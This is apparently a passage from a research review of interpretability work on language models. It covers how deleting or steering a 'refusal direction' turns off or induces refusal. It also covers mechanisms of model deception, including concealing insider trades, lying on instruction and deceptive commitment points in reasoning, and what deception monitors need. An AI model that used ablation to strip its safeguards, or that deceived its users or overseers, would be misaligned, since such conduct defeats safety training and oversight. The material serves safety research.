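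They also computed directions from prompts that mixed eleven kinds of refusal. In Qwen-7B, directions from five random draws of these prompts stopped between 17 and 64 per cent of refusals. According to the main text, a mixed direction stopped 70 to 87 per cent across three models, but in the appendix those figures are for directions built in other ways, and the mixed directions average 35 to 46 per cent. A researcher who tried only one of these directions could have concluded that refusal hardly depends on any single direction, or that it depends almost completely on one.

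### Deleting the direction at one token or everywhere

Che and Li measured how much the scope of the deletion matters. They computed a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B and edited it in three ways on the same 100 prompts.

| Edit | Change in refusal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One token, value set to the average for prompts that ask for an answer | −6 points | −11 to −2 |
| One token, value set to zero | −5 points | −10 to −1 |
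| Direction deleted at every layer and token | −45 points | −55 to −35 |

The direction's value at that one token is barely necessary for refusal, even though refusal depends heavily on the direction across the whole network. This is probably because other tokens carry the same information, and later layers read it from those tokens and write it back into the residual stream. Deleting the direction everywhere prevents this.

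The comparison changes layers and tokens together, so it can't show which matters more. In their subtraction experiments, Cheng and colleagues stopped most refusals by editing a single layer at every token, which suggests that tokens matter a good deal. However, subtraction can push a value below its usual level on harmless prompts, which makes it a stronger edit than Che and Li's removal.

Che and Li computed their direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse, so harmful content cannot explain the result. But a model that is told to refuse may not use the same mechanism as when it refuses to help with a crime.

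There is other evidence of redundancy between layers. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" refusal features, which stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones. Backups like these make a simple ablation misleading. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that deleting several difference-in-means directions from different layers stopped no more refusals than deleting one. This suggests that those directions largely repeat one signal and any backup lies elsewhere.

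The system prompt can also affect whether a model refuses. In another test, Arditi and colleagues deleted the direction and measured how often models complied with 159 harmful requests. Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9 per cent without a system prompt but only 4.4 per cent with its default one, so with that prompt it can refuse most harmful requests without this direction. Qwen 72B complied with 79.2 per cent without a system prompt and 78.0 per cent with its default one. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, although further tests suggested that the wording alone does not explain the difference.

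Deleting the direction also has side effects, though they seem modest. Wollschläger and colleagues found that it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 3 to 8 points in seven models. They then searched for a direction that would stop refusal with smaller side effects. Deleting that direction instead reduced the loss by 40 per cent on average, so stopping refusal did not require all of the original loss.

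### Refusals for other reasons

Most research on the refusal direction uses requests for serious harm. Joad and colleagues compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each kind.

Cosine similarities between these directions in Gemma-2-9B were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crime were nearly the same (0.92), but the similarity between the general safety direction and the one for incomplete questions was only 0.13. Sampling error can't easily explain such low figures, because safety directions computed from small random samples had an average similarity of 0.96 with the direction from the full set. Ten of the eleven directions were also computed with the same pool of harmless prompts, which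 should have made them more alike.

Joad and colleagues then deleted one direction derived from safety prompts and measured how often the models still refused. The table shows six of the eleven kinds. Before the deletion, Gemma had refused all of these prompts.

| Reason for refusing | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
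| Question is incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Question has no definite answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Task is beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Question treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |

In Gemma, the probability of necessity is 1 for hate speech and crime, but only 0.55 for questions that treat the model as a person. The figures for Llama and Qwen are less informative because Joad and colleagues chose the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour, and the other two models may never have refused some of them.

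One could reasonably defend the original claim by arguing that it covered only harmful requests and that asking for missing information is not really refusal, but that means no longer claiming that the direction is necessary for refusal in general. Deleting the direction also stopped more than half of Gemma's refusals of every non-safety kind, so the direction is not exclusive to safety.

### Causing refusal with natural values

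The evidence for sufficiency is stronger. Che and Li set the direction's value at one token to its average on prompts that ask the model to refuse, and refusal rose by 29 percentage points. An ordinary value at a single token can therefore cause refusals, but removing the direction there prevents few, as would also happen with an OR circuit.

Arditi and colleagues' edit is also milder than much steering, because they add the difference-in-means vector at its original length. In the earlier example with four prompts, this corresponds to a steering strength of 5, which keeps the harmless prompts' values within the natural range. But they add the same vector at every token, including tokens where harmful and harmless prompts may differ much less, so some of the resulting values may be unnatural.

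Joad and colleagues steered three models along each of their eleven directions. They used 100 prompts that call for a refusal and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the intact model refused half of each group. At full strength, nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything. Gemma's refusal rates were 92 to 100 per cent on the prompts that call for a refusal and 93 to 100 per cent on the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared control knob.

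This similarity is partly a ceiling effect. At about a third of the full strength, Gemma refused 38 per cent of harmless prompts with the direction for incomplete questions and 82 per cent with the one for professional advice. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete questions was an exception even at full strength, with refusal rates of about 50 per cent. So most of the directions can cause refusal, but they are not equally effective.

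The directions also produce different kinds of refusal. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person makes it emphasise that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete questions produces short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produce warnings about harm or illegality. A yes-or-no score misses these differences, though someone who wants a model to turn down dangerous requests would probably not accept "I don't understand" as the same behaviour.

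### The circuit that steering uses

Different directions may have similar effects because later layers process them the same way. Cheng and colleagues looked for the connections between components that transmit the effect of steering. They ran each prompt with and without the steering vector, and tested a circuit (a set of these connections) by setting every connection outside it to its value from the unsteered run.

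Between 8 and 11 per cent of the connections after the steered layer were enough to recover 85 per cent of the effect on the model's choice of tokens. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing by themselves. Cheng and colleagues also compared the difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more, and a circuit found for one vector also worked for the others. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect.

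These vectors therefore seem to work through much the same mechanisms. However, part of the similarity may come from the training, because the training examples included harmful replies that Cheng and colleagues produced by steering with the difference-in-means vector.

They also found that the vector mainly changes the information that attention heads carry over from earlier tokens, rather than which tokens the heads attend to. Holding each head's choice of tokens at its unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83 per cent on average, while doing the same for the information carried over reduced it by 64 per cent.

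In Gemma 2 2B, most of the effect remained when up to about 40 per cent of the vector's entries, chosen at random, were set to zero. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many dimensions. Another possible explanation is that the full vector is stronger than it needs to be, so a weakened version still passes the threshold for refusal.

These results all come from steered runs. An ordinary harmful request may lead to refusal through the same circuit, or partly through other connections that steering does not use. Finding out which would require testing the circuit on unsteered refusals.

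### A cone of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues challenge the word "single" more directly. They used an optimiser to search for directions that stop refusal of harmful requests when deleted, cause refusal of harmless ones when added, and otherwise change little. They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call *concept cones*. A cone with N dimensions contains every direction of the form

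r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,

where the vectors b are perpendicular to each other, and the numbers λ are zero or positive but not all zero. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. More of the directions in a cone failed as its dimension grew, and they failed sooner in small models than in large ones.

If every direction in a cone passes both tests, no single one can be the refusal direction. This does not mean that the model has several mechanisms for refusal. Suppose a model refuses when its values along b₁ and b₂ add up to more than 6:

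| Prompt and edit | Values along b₁ and b₂ | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, unedited | (5, 5) | 10 | refuses |
| Harmful, b₁ deleted | (0, 5) | 5 | answers |
| Harmful, b₂ deleted | (5, 0) | 5 | answers |
| Harmless, unedited | (1, 1) | 2 | answers |
| Harmless, 5 added along b₁ | (6, 1) | 7 | refuses |
| Harmless, 5 added along b₂ | (1, 6) | 7 | refuses |

Both directions are necessary and sufficient on these prompts, and so is every direction between them. But whether the model refuses depends on only one number, the sum. The two-dimensional cone exists because any direction that overlaps enough with (1, 1) changes this sum.

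Wollschläger and colleagues recognise that perpendicular directions may not be independent. When they deleted one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter condition called *representational independence*. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer under study,

cos(h, λ) is the same with and without μ deleted, and cos(h, μ) is the same with and without λ deleted,

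where h is the activation at that layer. The researchers added this condition to their search and still found several directions that stopped refusals when deleted, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting several of them together stopped more refusals than deleting one.

They conclude that several independent mechanisms control refusal. The evidence is suggestive, but two independent representations can still contribute to the same later decision. In the toy model, deleting either direction for a harmful prompt with the values (9, 9) leaves a sum of 9, so the model still refuses. Deleting both directions stops the refusal. The larger effect of combined deletions therefore does not distinguish separate mechanisms from separate inputs to the same mechanism.

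Like Arditi and colleagues, Wollschläger and colleagues select directions by their effects, but on a larger scale, and their optimiser might find a direction that the model does not normally use. To address this, they searched for additions to the prompt that weaken one of the independent directions, and found some that also led the model to comply with 36 per cent of harmful requests. This shows that inputs can affect that direction, although text optimised to do so is not ordinary input. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed more distinct mechanisms because all the optimiser's examples of refusal and compliance came from interventions on the original direction.

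### Where refusal has its zero

Even a model that uses one direction need not treat a value of zero as the absence of refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, propose measuring refusal from the average harmless activation. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant moves the zero point. If m₀ and m₁ are the average harmless and harmful activations and r = m₁ − m₀, the amount of refusal in an activation h is

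a = (h − m₀)·r / (r·r).

This gives 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful average. In the four-prompt example, m₀ is (2, 2) and r is (3, 4). Projecting out the direction, the usual way to delete it, gives a = (0 − 14)/25 = −0.56, which overshoots the harmless average by more than half the distance between the two averages.

Deleting the direction does little visible damage in most chat models, but Marshall and colleagues found that it made a recurrent language model produce gibberish. When they set a to 0 instead, the model answered in coherent sentences. String matching would have counted the gibberish as evidence that the direction was necessary for refusal.

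Marshall and colleagues tested this approach on ten models. In Llama 3 8B, setting a to 0 or 1 largely determined whether the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. This is good evidence that one number, measured from a sensible starting point, largely controls refusal. However, the control was incomplete, and it worked best with values somewhat beyond the two averages. Some information about whether to refuse apparently remains elsewhere in the activation. They suggest that the vector may be imperfect or that the edit may not erase everything, but more thorough linear erasure with LEACE did not help.

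### Recognising harm and refusing

The original direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, so it could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models represent harm and refusal in different places. They compute a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply.

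Requests that the model handles wrongly help to separate its representation of harmfulness from its refusal signal. When a model answers a harmful request, its activation at the last token of the prompt resembles its activations for harmless requests that it answers. At the end of the instruction, activations tend to group by whether the request is harmful instead. Zhao and colleagues also report that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

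Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, so both pass the usual test of sufficiency. To distinguish them, Zhao and colleagues appended a question about whether the request could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No".

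This is convincing evidence that the directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that steering along the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it is also a word that can begin a refusal, so the direction could produce it whatever the model's judgement. When a reader raised a similar point, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. Asking a question for which "Yes" means harmless would distinguish between the two explanations.

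Joad and colleagues provide independent evidence that the usual refusal direction, which comes from comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, contains a good deal besides the decision to refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, they compared harmless prompts that the model refused by mistake with harmless prompts that it answered. The difference between these groups should reflect refusal more than harm. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one. Comparing refused and answered harmful prompts gave a direction with a similarity of about 0.5 to the usual one.

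Separate representations can still be steps in the same process. A model might first recognise harm and then use that information to decide whether to refuse, so deleting either representation could stop the refusal. *HARC* (July 2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harm and refusal directions before the reply begins. It tries to strengthen the link between them by training models to keep the two directions coupled.

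### The version that survives

The experiments support the claim that at least one direction can control refusal in each chat model tested. Deleting it throughout the network stops many refusals of openly harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse most harmless ones. The evidence is stronger for sufficiency than for necessity because some of these effects occur at values the direction takes naturally, although the rest of the network has to be working. The direction is necessary in some models and for some kinds of request, but may not be when a system prompt gives the model another reason to refuse.

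Editing one direction can be enough to control most refusals of harmful requests, but other directions can also work, and the model does not represent harm, inability and missing information as the same thing. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al.) is therefore too strong a title, because it suggests that ordinary refusals depend on one direction alone.

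## Deception: necessary and sufficient for which behaviour?

Refusal is usually visible in the reply, but deception is harder to recognise because a model can produce the same false sentence by mistake, through unlucky sampling, because it was instructed to, or to gain something by misleading the reader. A feature can be necessary for one of these behaviours and irrelevant to the others, so researchers have to define which behaviour they count as deception before they can tell whether the feature is necessary for it.

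*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the problem by describing a system that flips two coins. One coin determines whether the system announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it says it will admit this to the user. With fair coins, a quarter of its announcements combine an illegal trade with a refusal to admit it. These look deceptive, but the coins are independent, and nothing in the system selects concealment for its effect on the user.

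The coin for admission would still pass both causal tests if the outcome were "an announcement that looks deceptive". It is necessary because turning it over always removes the deceptive appearance, and it is sufficient whenever the other coin shows "trade". Both results are correct, but they concern an outcome that has little to do with deceiving anyone.

### Four misattributions

Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system has, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. The objective can come from outside the system. Four errors can make other behaviour look like deceit:

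- *Deferred commitment* treats a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made that choice.
- *Selection misattribution* treats a false answer that the sampler happened to pick as the answer the model preferred.
- *Utility misattribution* treats a preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the advantage of misleading someone contributes to it.
- *Emergence misattribution* treats a deceptive strategy as the model's own invention when the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

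Shkolnikov tested for each error in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In a guessing game, the models saw ten options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could hold a secret choice that another lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt had stated the secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9 per cent. In the first version, the models had not chosen an option, so their contradictory answers were not lies about which one they had chosen.

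Shkolnikov studied selection by asking counting questions about an equipment log. The sampler's settings often made it impossible to sample the false answer. When the settings allowed it, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model gave the true answer a higher probability.

Sampling noise can mislead a test of necessity. Suppose the true answer, "Yes", has a logit of 2.0 and "No" has a logit of 1.0. The sampler adds random noise of 0.20 to "Yes" and 1.25 to "No", so the model answers "No", by 2.25 to 2.20. Any feature that contributes 0.1 to the logit for "No" was necessary for this false answer, because deleting it lowers the total for "No" to 2.15. But the true answer had the higher logit with or without that feature.

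The stock-trading experiments come closest to testing for deceit. The model plays a trading system that has acted on a confidential tip, and a manager asks whether it received non-public information. When no money depended on the answer, the model's preference for concealment was higher if the manager in the prompt knew nothing about the tip than if she already knew. The difference was 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. This is evidence that the chance to mislead someone affects the answer. However, the difference was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively worded questions, and only 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones. A follow-up did not establish that the manager's beliefs explained the effect.

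The evidence about advantage is weaker. Telling Gemma to maximise returns increased concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains, but also by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. A model pursuing profit should have concealed less when concealment forfeited the gains. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably pass checks that they understood the payoff rules.

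In the last experiment, adding an explicit instruction to credit public analysis and leave out the tip raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with supplying only a motive. Deleting a feature can stop concealment whether the prompt supplied the strategy or the model devised it, so the strategy's origin matters less when testing whether the feature causes concealment in a given prompt. The origin matters when generalising to other cases, because a feature that carries an instruction from the prompt may play no part in a strategy learnt in training.

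### Truthful and still misleading

Suppose a model sells used cars, and 100 buyers ask about a fault it knows about. A researcher records the replies, deletes one of the model's internal features and runs the same conversations again.

| Unedited reply | Conversations | Admits the fault after deletion | Evades the question after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the fault | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Evades the question | 20 | 0 | 20 |
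| Admits the fault | 40 | 40 | 0 |

After the deletion, the model no longer denies any fault, so the probability of necessity for false statements is 40/40 = 1. But denial and evasion both mislead the buyer. The deletion reduces the number of misled buyers only from 60 to 50, so the probability of necessity for misleading the buyer is 10/60 = 0.17. The edit would look like a complete success under the MASK benchmark's rule, which counts statements that contradict the model's own belief.

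A feature can also be necessary for one kind of deception but not another. Concealing a tip from a manager who doesn't know about it might require a feature that represents what the listener already knows. Deleting that feature might have no effect on whether a model names the wrong capital of Australia when a user asks it to lie.

### Commitment points

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) avoid some of this ambiguity by building five environments in which the rules determine the label and no prompt instructs the model to deceive.

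| Environment | The model's task | Deceptive action |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Play cards face down and claim their rank | At least one card does not match the claim |
| Maze Guide | Direct an explorer who sees only part of a maze | The recommended move is not on a shortest path |
| Investment Advisor | Recommend a product to a client | The product has the highest commission, the lowest return and the highest risk |
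| Car Sales | Answer a buyer's question about a known defect | The seller conceals the defect |
| Offer Negotiation | Respond to a job offer | The candidate invents a higher offer |

The labels are mechanical, but they describe actions rather than intentions. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that a wrong turn in the maze counts as deceptive even if the model misread the map. The prompts also supply the motives. For example, the guide's prompt gives it the goal of keeping the explorer in the maze longer.

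They studied four models that write out their reasoning before they act. For each situation they sampled several replies and kept one honest and one deceptive reply if both occurred. They then cut the reasoning after sentence k, sampled 50 continuations, and calculated p(k), the share that ended in deception. The change at that sentence is

Δ_k = p(k) − p(k−1).

A *commitment point* is a sentence with Δ_k above 0.3. For example, if 20 of 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 38 of 50 are deceptive after it, the rate rises from 0.40 to 0.76, so the sentence is a commitment point. The standard error of such a difference is at most about 0.10, so chance would rarely produce a jump this large at any one sentence. To save computing time, Merrill and Srivastava searched for the largest jump in each trace and measured only 14 or 15 cuts on average.

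| Model | Deceptive traces with a commitment point |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% |

The points came fairly late, on average between 57 and 67 per cent of the way through the reasoning. They also seem meaningful to human readers. A majority of readers predicted deception in 26.1 per cent of cases when the excerpt stopped just before the sentence, and in 78.7 per cent when the sentence was included.

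Still, most deceptive traces in three of the four models have no commitment point. The model may drift towards deception gradually, or the situation may make deception likely before the reasoning starts. The share also varies between tasks, from 2.0 per cent for Qwen-14B in Offer Negotiation to 81.8 per cent for Qwen-7B in Maze Guide. Any mechanism found at commitment points therefore explains only some of the deception in these environments, and perhaps very little in GPT-OSS-20B. Keeping only situations that produced both honest and deceptive replies also excludes those in which a model always deceives.

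### Patching heads at the commitment point

To find the attention heads involved, Merrill and Srivastava kept the reasoning before a commitment point fixed and compared the deceptive sentence with an honest continuation. They copied heads' outputs from the honest run into the deceptive run and measured how much this lowered the deceptive sentence's probability. They chose each model's heads on Bluff, then tested the same heads in the other environments.

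The table shows the average reduction in the probability of each token of the deceptive sentence, excluding Bluff. The final column shows the reduction from replacing the selected heads' outputs with outputs from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces.

| Model | Heads selected | Honest outputs, selected heads | Honest outputs, random heads | Unrelated deceptive outputs, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
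| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 52.8% | 12.6% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 48.2% | 11.4% | 20.6% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 30.7% | 3.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 77.3% | 28.8% | 69.1% |

Attention heads chosen on a card game also matter when the model sells cars or negotiates a salary. This is the most impressive part of the result, because heads chosen by luck on one task would not matter on the others.

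The measure concerns one exact sentence, though, which is much narrower than deception. Halving the probability of each token makes a ten-token sentence about a thousand times less likely, but the model can still express the same deceptive plan in other words. A 52.8 per cent reduction therefore does not mean that the model deceives half as often.

Inserting unrelated deceptive outputs serves as a control. It should change little if the selected heads carry only the difference between honesty and deception. In GPT-OSS-20B, it has almost as large an effect as inserting honest outputs. In the two Qwen models, honest outputs have more than twice the effect of unrelated deceptive ones, which is better evidence that honesty matters. But the honest sentence also differs from the deceptive one in its wording and immediate subject. Outputs from a different deceptive continuation of the same reasoning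 would have been a better control, because they change the words and keep the deception.

Merrill and Srivastava measured actual behaviour in a smaller steering experiment on Qwen-7B. They took ten points per environment from which the model usually went on to deceive, and steered the selected heads towards honesty for the first 50 tokens. Deception fell from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent. By the lower bound on the probability of necessity, at least 18 per cent of the continuations that were deceptive without steering would not have been deceptive with it. They regard the effect as a minimum for what stronger steering could achieve, since the model can return to deception once the steering ends.

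The patching shows that particular deceptive sentences depend partly on these heads, though the evidence is convincing only in the Qwen models and much weaker in GPT-OSS-20B. The steering shows modest control over behaviour. Neither experiment shows that the heads are necessary for deception. To test that, researchers could replace the heads' outputs throughout the reasoning and count how many replies were still deceptive.

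### Ablation in a model told to lie

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) report something closer to necessity, but for a different outcome, false answers given on instruction. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions falsely. Zeroing MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply, often made the model tell the truth instead. The same edit had much less effect when the model was supposed to answer truthfully.

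They then used a greedy search to find individual attention heads, first choosing the head whose deletion reduced lying most, then the head whose deletion reduced it most when combined with the first, and so on. They used questions on which the model lied more than 90 per cent of the time when told to, and erred less than 10 per cent of the time otherwise. Deleting 12 of the 1,024 heads brought lying down to the ordinary error rate. By the same lower bound as before, at least roughly 89 per cent of these lies depended on the 12 heads.

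General damage from zero ablation is unlikely to explain the drop in lying. Huan and colleagues measured lying as one minus the probability of the correct answer, so nonsense would have counted as lying, and the edited model could score lower only by giving the correct answer more probability.

However, as with the instructed lies in Liars' Bench, the heads may be necessary for following the instruction to lie rather than for lying itself. Huan and colleagues found that the formatting tokens draw on words such as "lie" and "deceive" at around layers 11 and 12, and that blocking this connection also disrupts the lie. A model that loses the instruction will presumably answer the question normally. Truthful answers are a poor control because they need no special instruction. A better test would be to delete the same heads while asking the model to answer in French or to spell the answer backwards.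 If it ignored those requests too, the heads would not be specific to deception.

Experiments can partly settle whether such results apply to deception that nobody requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B either an instruction to deceive or a scenario with an incentive to deceive. Difference-in-means directions taken from the replies in the two settings had cosine similarities of about 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. The settings apparently share something, but much of each direction is different.

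Steering away from the instructed direction turned 97 per cent of the spontaneous fabrications into honest replies. Steering away from the spontaneous direction did the same for 86 per cent, and random directions for 35 per cent. Luikham had few fabrications to test, but the gap between real and random directions is large. The 35 per cent rate suggests that many of these fabrications were easy to disturb. Some might have disappeared in a second run without steering, if the model samples its replies or the judge makes errors. Luikham's results show that a direction learnt from instructed lies can control uninstructed ones, but not that the heads found by Huan and colleagues are necessary for both.

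### Choosing features by their effect

Selecting components by their effect on behaviour, as researchers did with refusal directions, makes sense if the goal is to control the model. But it is circular to then use the same effect as evidence that the components represent deception.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) studies deception in Qwen3-4B using transcoders, which are networks that replace an MLP with a larger set of sparsely active features. Lim and colleagues gave the model a secret word, told it that the word had to stay hidden, and then asked for the word. They counted a reply as deceptive if it did not reveal the secret. This definition is very broad, since it includes replies in which the model openly says it can't share the word and so misleads nobody.

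They traced features from words such as "private" and "hidden" to the output and steered each one related to secrecy or negation. They kept the 112 that flipped the outcome as "deception features". They then steered the ten most common of these on 100 prompts, and pushing them down made the model reveal every secret it had previously kept.

Features selected because they change the model's response to one prompt can fail on others. Suppose 10,000 features have no connection with secrecy, but a strong push on any of them flips the model's response to a given prompt 1 per cent of the time by disrupting the model. Keeping the ones that flip it leaves about 100 features, of which only about one would work on a new prompt. Lim and colleagues had narrowed down their candidates first, so their features are probably not all accidents.

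The steering controls were 100 groups of ten features drawn at random from the rest of the 112. Every control feature had passed the same selection as the top ten, so selection alone can't explain the top ten's advantage. The comparison shows that the top ten control this outcome better than other selected features, but not how the 112 compare with features that didn't pass the selection, or whether these features work on other kinds of deception.

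Another weakness is that the control features were active less often than the top ten, which Lim and colleagues chose because they were active on 55 to 95 per cent of the prompts. The experiment changed a feature's value x to x + 5x or x − 5x, which does nothing when the feature is inactive, because x is then zero. The top ten could therefore outperform the controls simply because they were edited more often. Controls matched for how often and how strongly they are active would remove this advantage.

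The edits also differ greatly from ordinary removal. Pushing a feature down sets it to −4x, although such features are normally zero or positive. Pushing the top ten features up made the model withhold the secret on 21 per cent of the prompts where it had revealed it, but reveal it on 50 per cent of the prompts where it had withheld it. A strong push in either direction can therefore break secrecy, which suggests that at least part of the effect comes from disrupting the instruction.

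Selecting components for their effects is less of a problem when the final test differs from the one used to select them, as in Merrill and Srivastava's use of new environments. A stronger test would select components that lower the probability of deceptive sentences, then count deceptive outcomes using the same components and natural values.

### Control, and half of an interchange test

Other results also show that steering can change whether a model deceives, but they don't establish how the model normally deceives. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) steered AI agents towards honesty, which reduced deceptive outcomes from 50.0 to 27.0 per cent. It steered only the 264 runs predicted to be prone to deception. Of the 216 that had been deceptive, 121 became honest, but 13 of the 48 that had been honest became deceptive.

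*Rift* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B that separated lies from honest answers well but did not control them. Adding it produced a specific false answer on none of eight facts, and subtracting it restored the truth on none of eight. Moderate pushes made the model say it was unsure. With only eight facts, a true success rate of 20 per cent would still produce no successes about one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the direction has no effect.

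Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, come closer to testing sufficiency at natural values. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether statements were true, and replaced attention head outputs in honest runs with the average outputs from runs where the model had been told to lie. Replacing the outputs of a handful of heads in the middle layers reproduced most of the shift towards the wrong answer, while replacing those of the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

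The change these heads produce may not be specific to lying. In the lying runs, the direction separating true from false statements started out the same as in honest runs, then turned until it was nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues found a similar turn when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's viewpoint, a task that involves no deception.

Their causal experiment runs only from lying to honesty. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests the opposite direction by copying outputs from runs with correct answers into runs with wrong ones. It patches one head at a time, so it can rank heads but can't show whether a set of them is necessary. In three models, the heads' effects on lying and on agreeing with a mistaken user had correlations of 0.49 to 0.93, so some of the same heads matter for both behaviours.

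No 2026 study appears to have both installed and removed the same deception feature at natural values. Che and Li provide the method, but none of the features they tested concerns deception. Merrill and Srivastava's paired traces would suit it well. Researchers could copy a feature's value in both directions between the honest and deceptive traces from one situation, then sample complete replies and label them by the environment's rules. In Car Sales, they could also vary whether the buyer already knows about the defect. If a feature's effect disappeared when the buyer already knew and so could not be misled about it, that would be much better evidence that the feature is connected with deception than a change in the number of false statements.

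## What detecting, suppressing and ruling out a behaviour each require

Few safety measures need a feature to be both necessary and sufficient. A monitor needs a feature that is active when the model deceives and inactive when it doesn't, whether or not the feature causes anything. Deleting a feature suppresses deception only if the model deceives less without it. Researchers who want to cause deception, for example to create test cases for a monitor, need only a sufficient feature. Ruling out deception is the most demanding, because the feature must be necessary on every relevant input, meaning that no other mechanism can produce deception.

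Suppose a model sells used cars, and 100 buyers ask about a fault. It conceals the fault from 40 buyers and admits it to 60. A feature for sales pressure causes 30 of the concealments, and a separate route causes the other 10. A second feature represents a contradiction between the reply and the model's information about the car, but no later layer uses it. A third feature represents the fault itself, and both routes to concealment depend on it.

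| Feature | Active when the model conceals | Active when it admits | Concealments after deletion | Effect of adding it to honest conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pressure | 30 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 10 | model conceals the fault |
| Contradiction | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 40 | none |
| Knowledge of the fault | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 0 | already active |

The contradiction feature detects concealment perfectly, but its probability of necessity is 0. Deleting the sales pressure feature prevents three quarters of the concealments, but a monitor based on it misses the other quarter. The feature for knowledge of the fault has a probability of necessity of 1, but it is useless for detection because it is active in every conversation. Deleting it ends concealment only because the model no longer has the information, so buyers still aren't told about the fault.

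### Signals that may be by-products

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a feature that is active whenever a model deceives could be a cause of the deception or a "side product". For example, a feature that distinguishes true from false statements, whoever makes them, would be useful to a lie detector even if it had no influence on whether the model lies. They compare such signals to stress in people. Interrogators can look for stress because people often feel it when they lie, although nobody needs to be stressed to lie.

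Whether a feature helps cause deception or is only a by-product of it matters little while a monitor reads the same kinds of conversation as those in its test set. It matters more when the conversations change, because a by-product is only as reliable as its link to the behaviour. In people, for example, stress can accompany lying, but a practised liar may feel none. The difference also matters if developers penalise the model whenever the feature is active. Training can then remove a by-product without reducing the deception, whereas removing a feature that deception needs would at least force the model to deceive in another way. But a causal feature can also generalise badly, because the model may deceive in a way that doesn't use it.

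Some kinds of deception may have no shared signal. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program doesn't need a feature for discovered attacks, because a general search for good moves can produce them. Smith and colleagues doubt that language models work exactly this way, but they expect simple, reflex-like forms of deception to have separate mechanisms.

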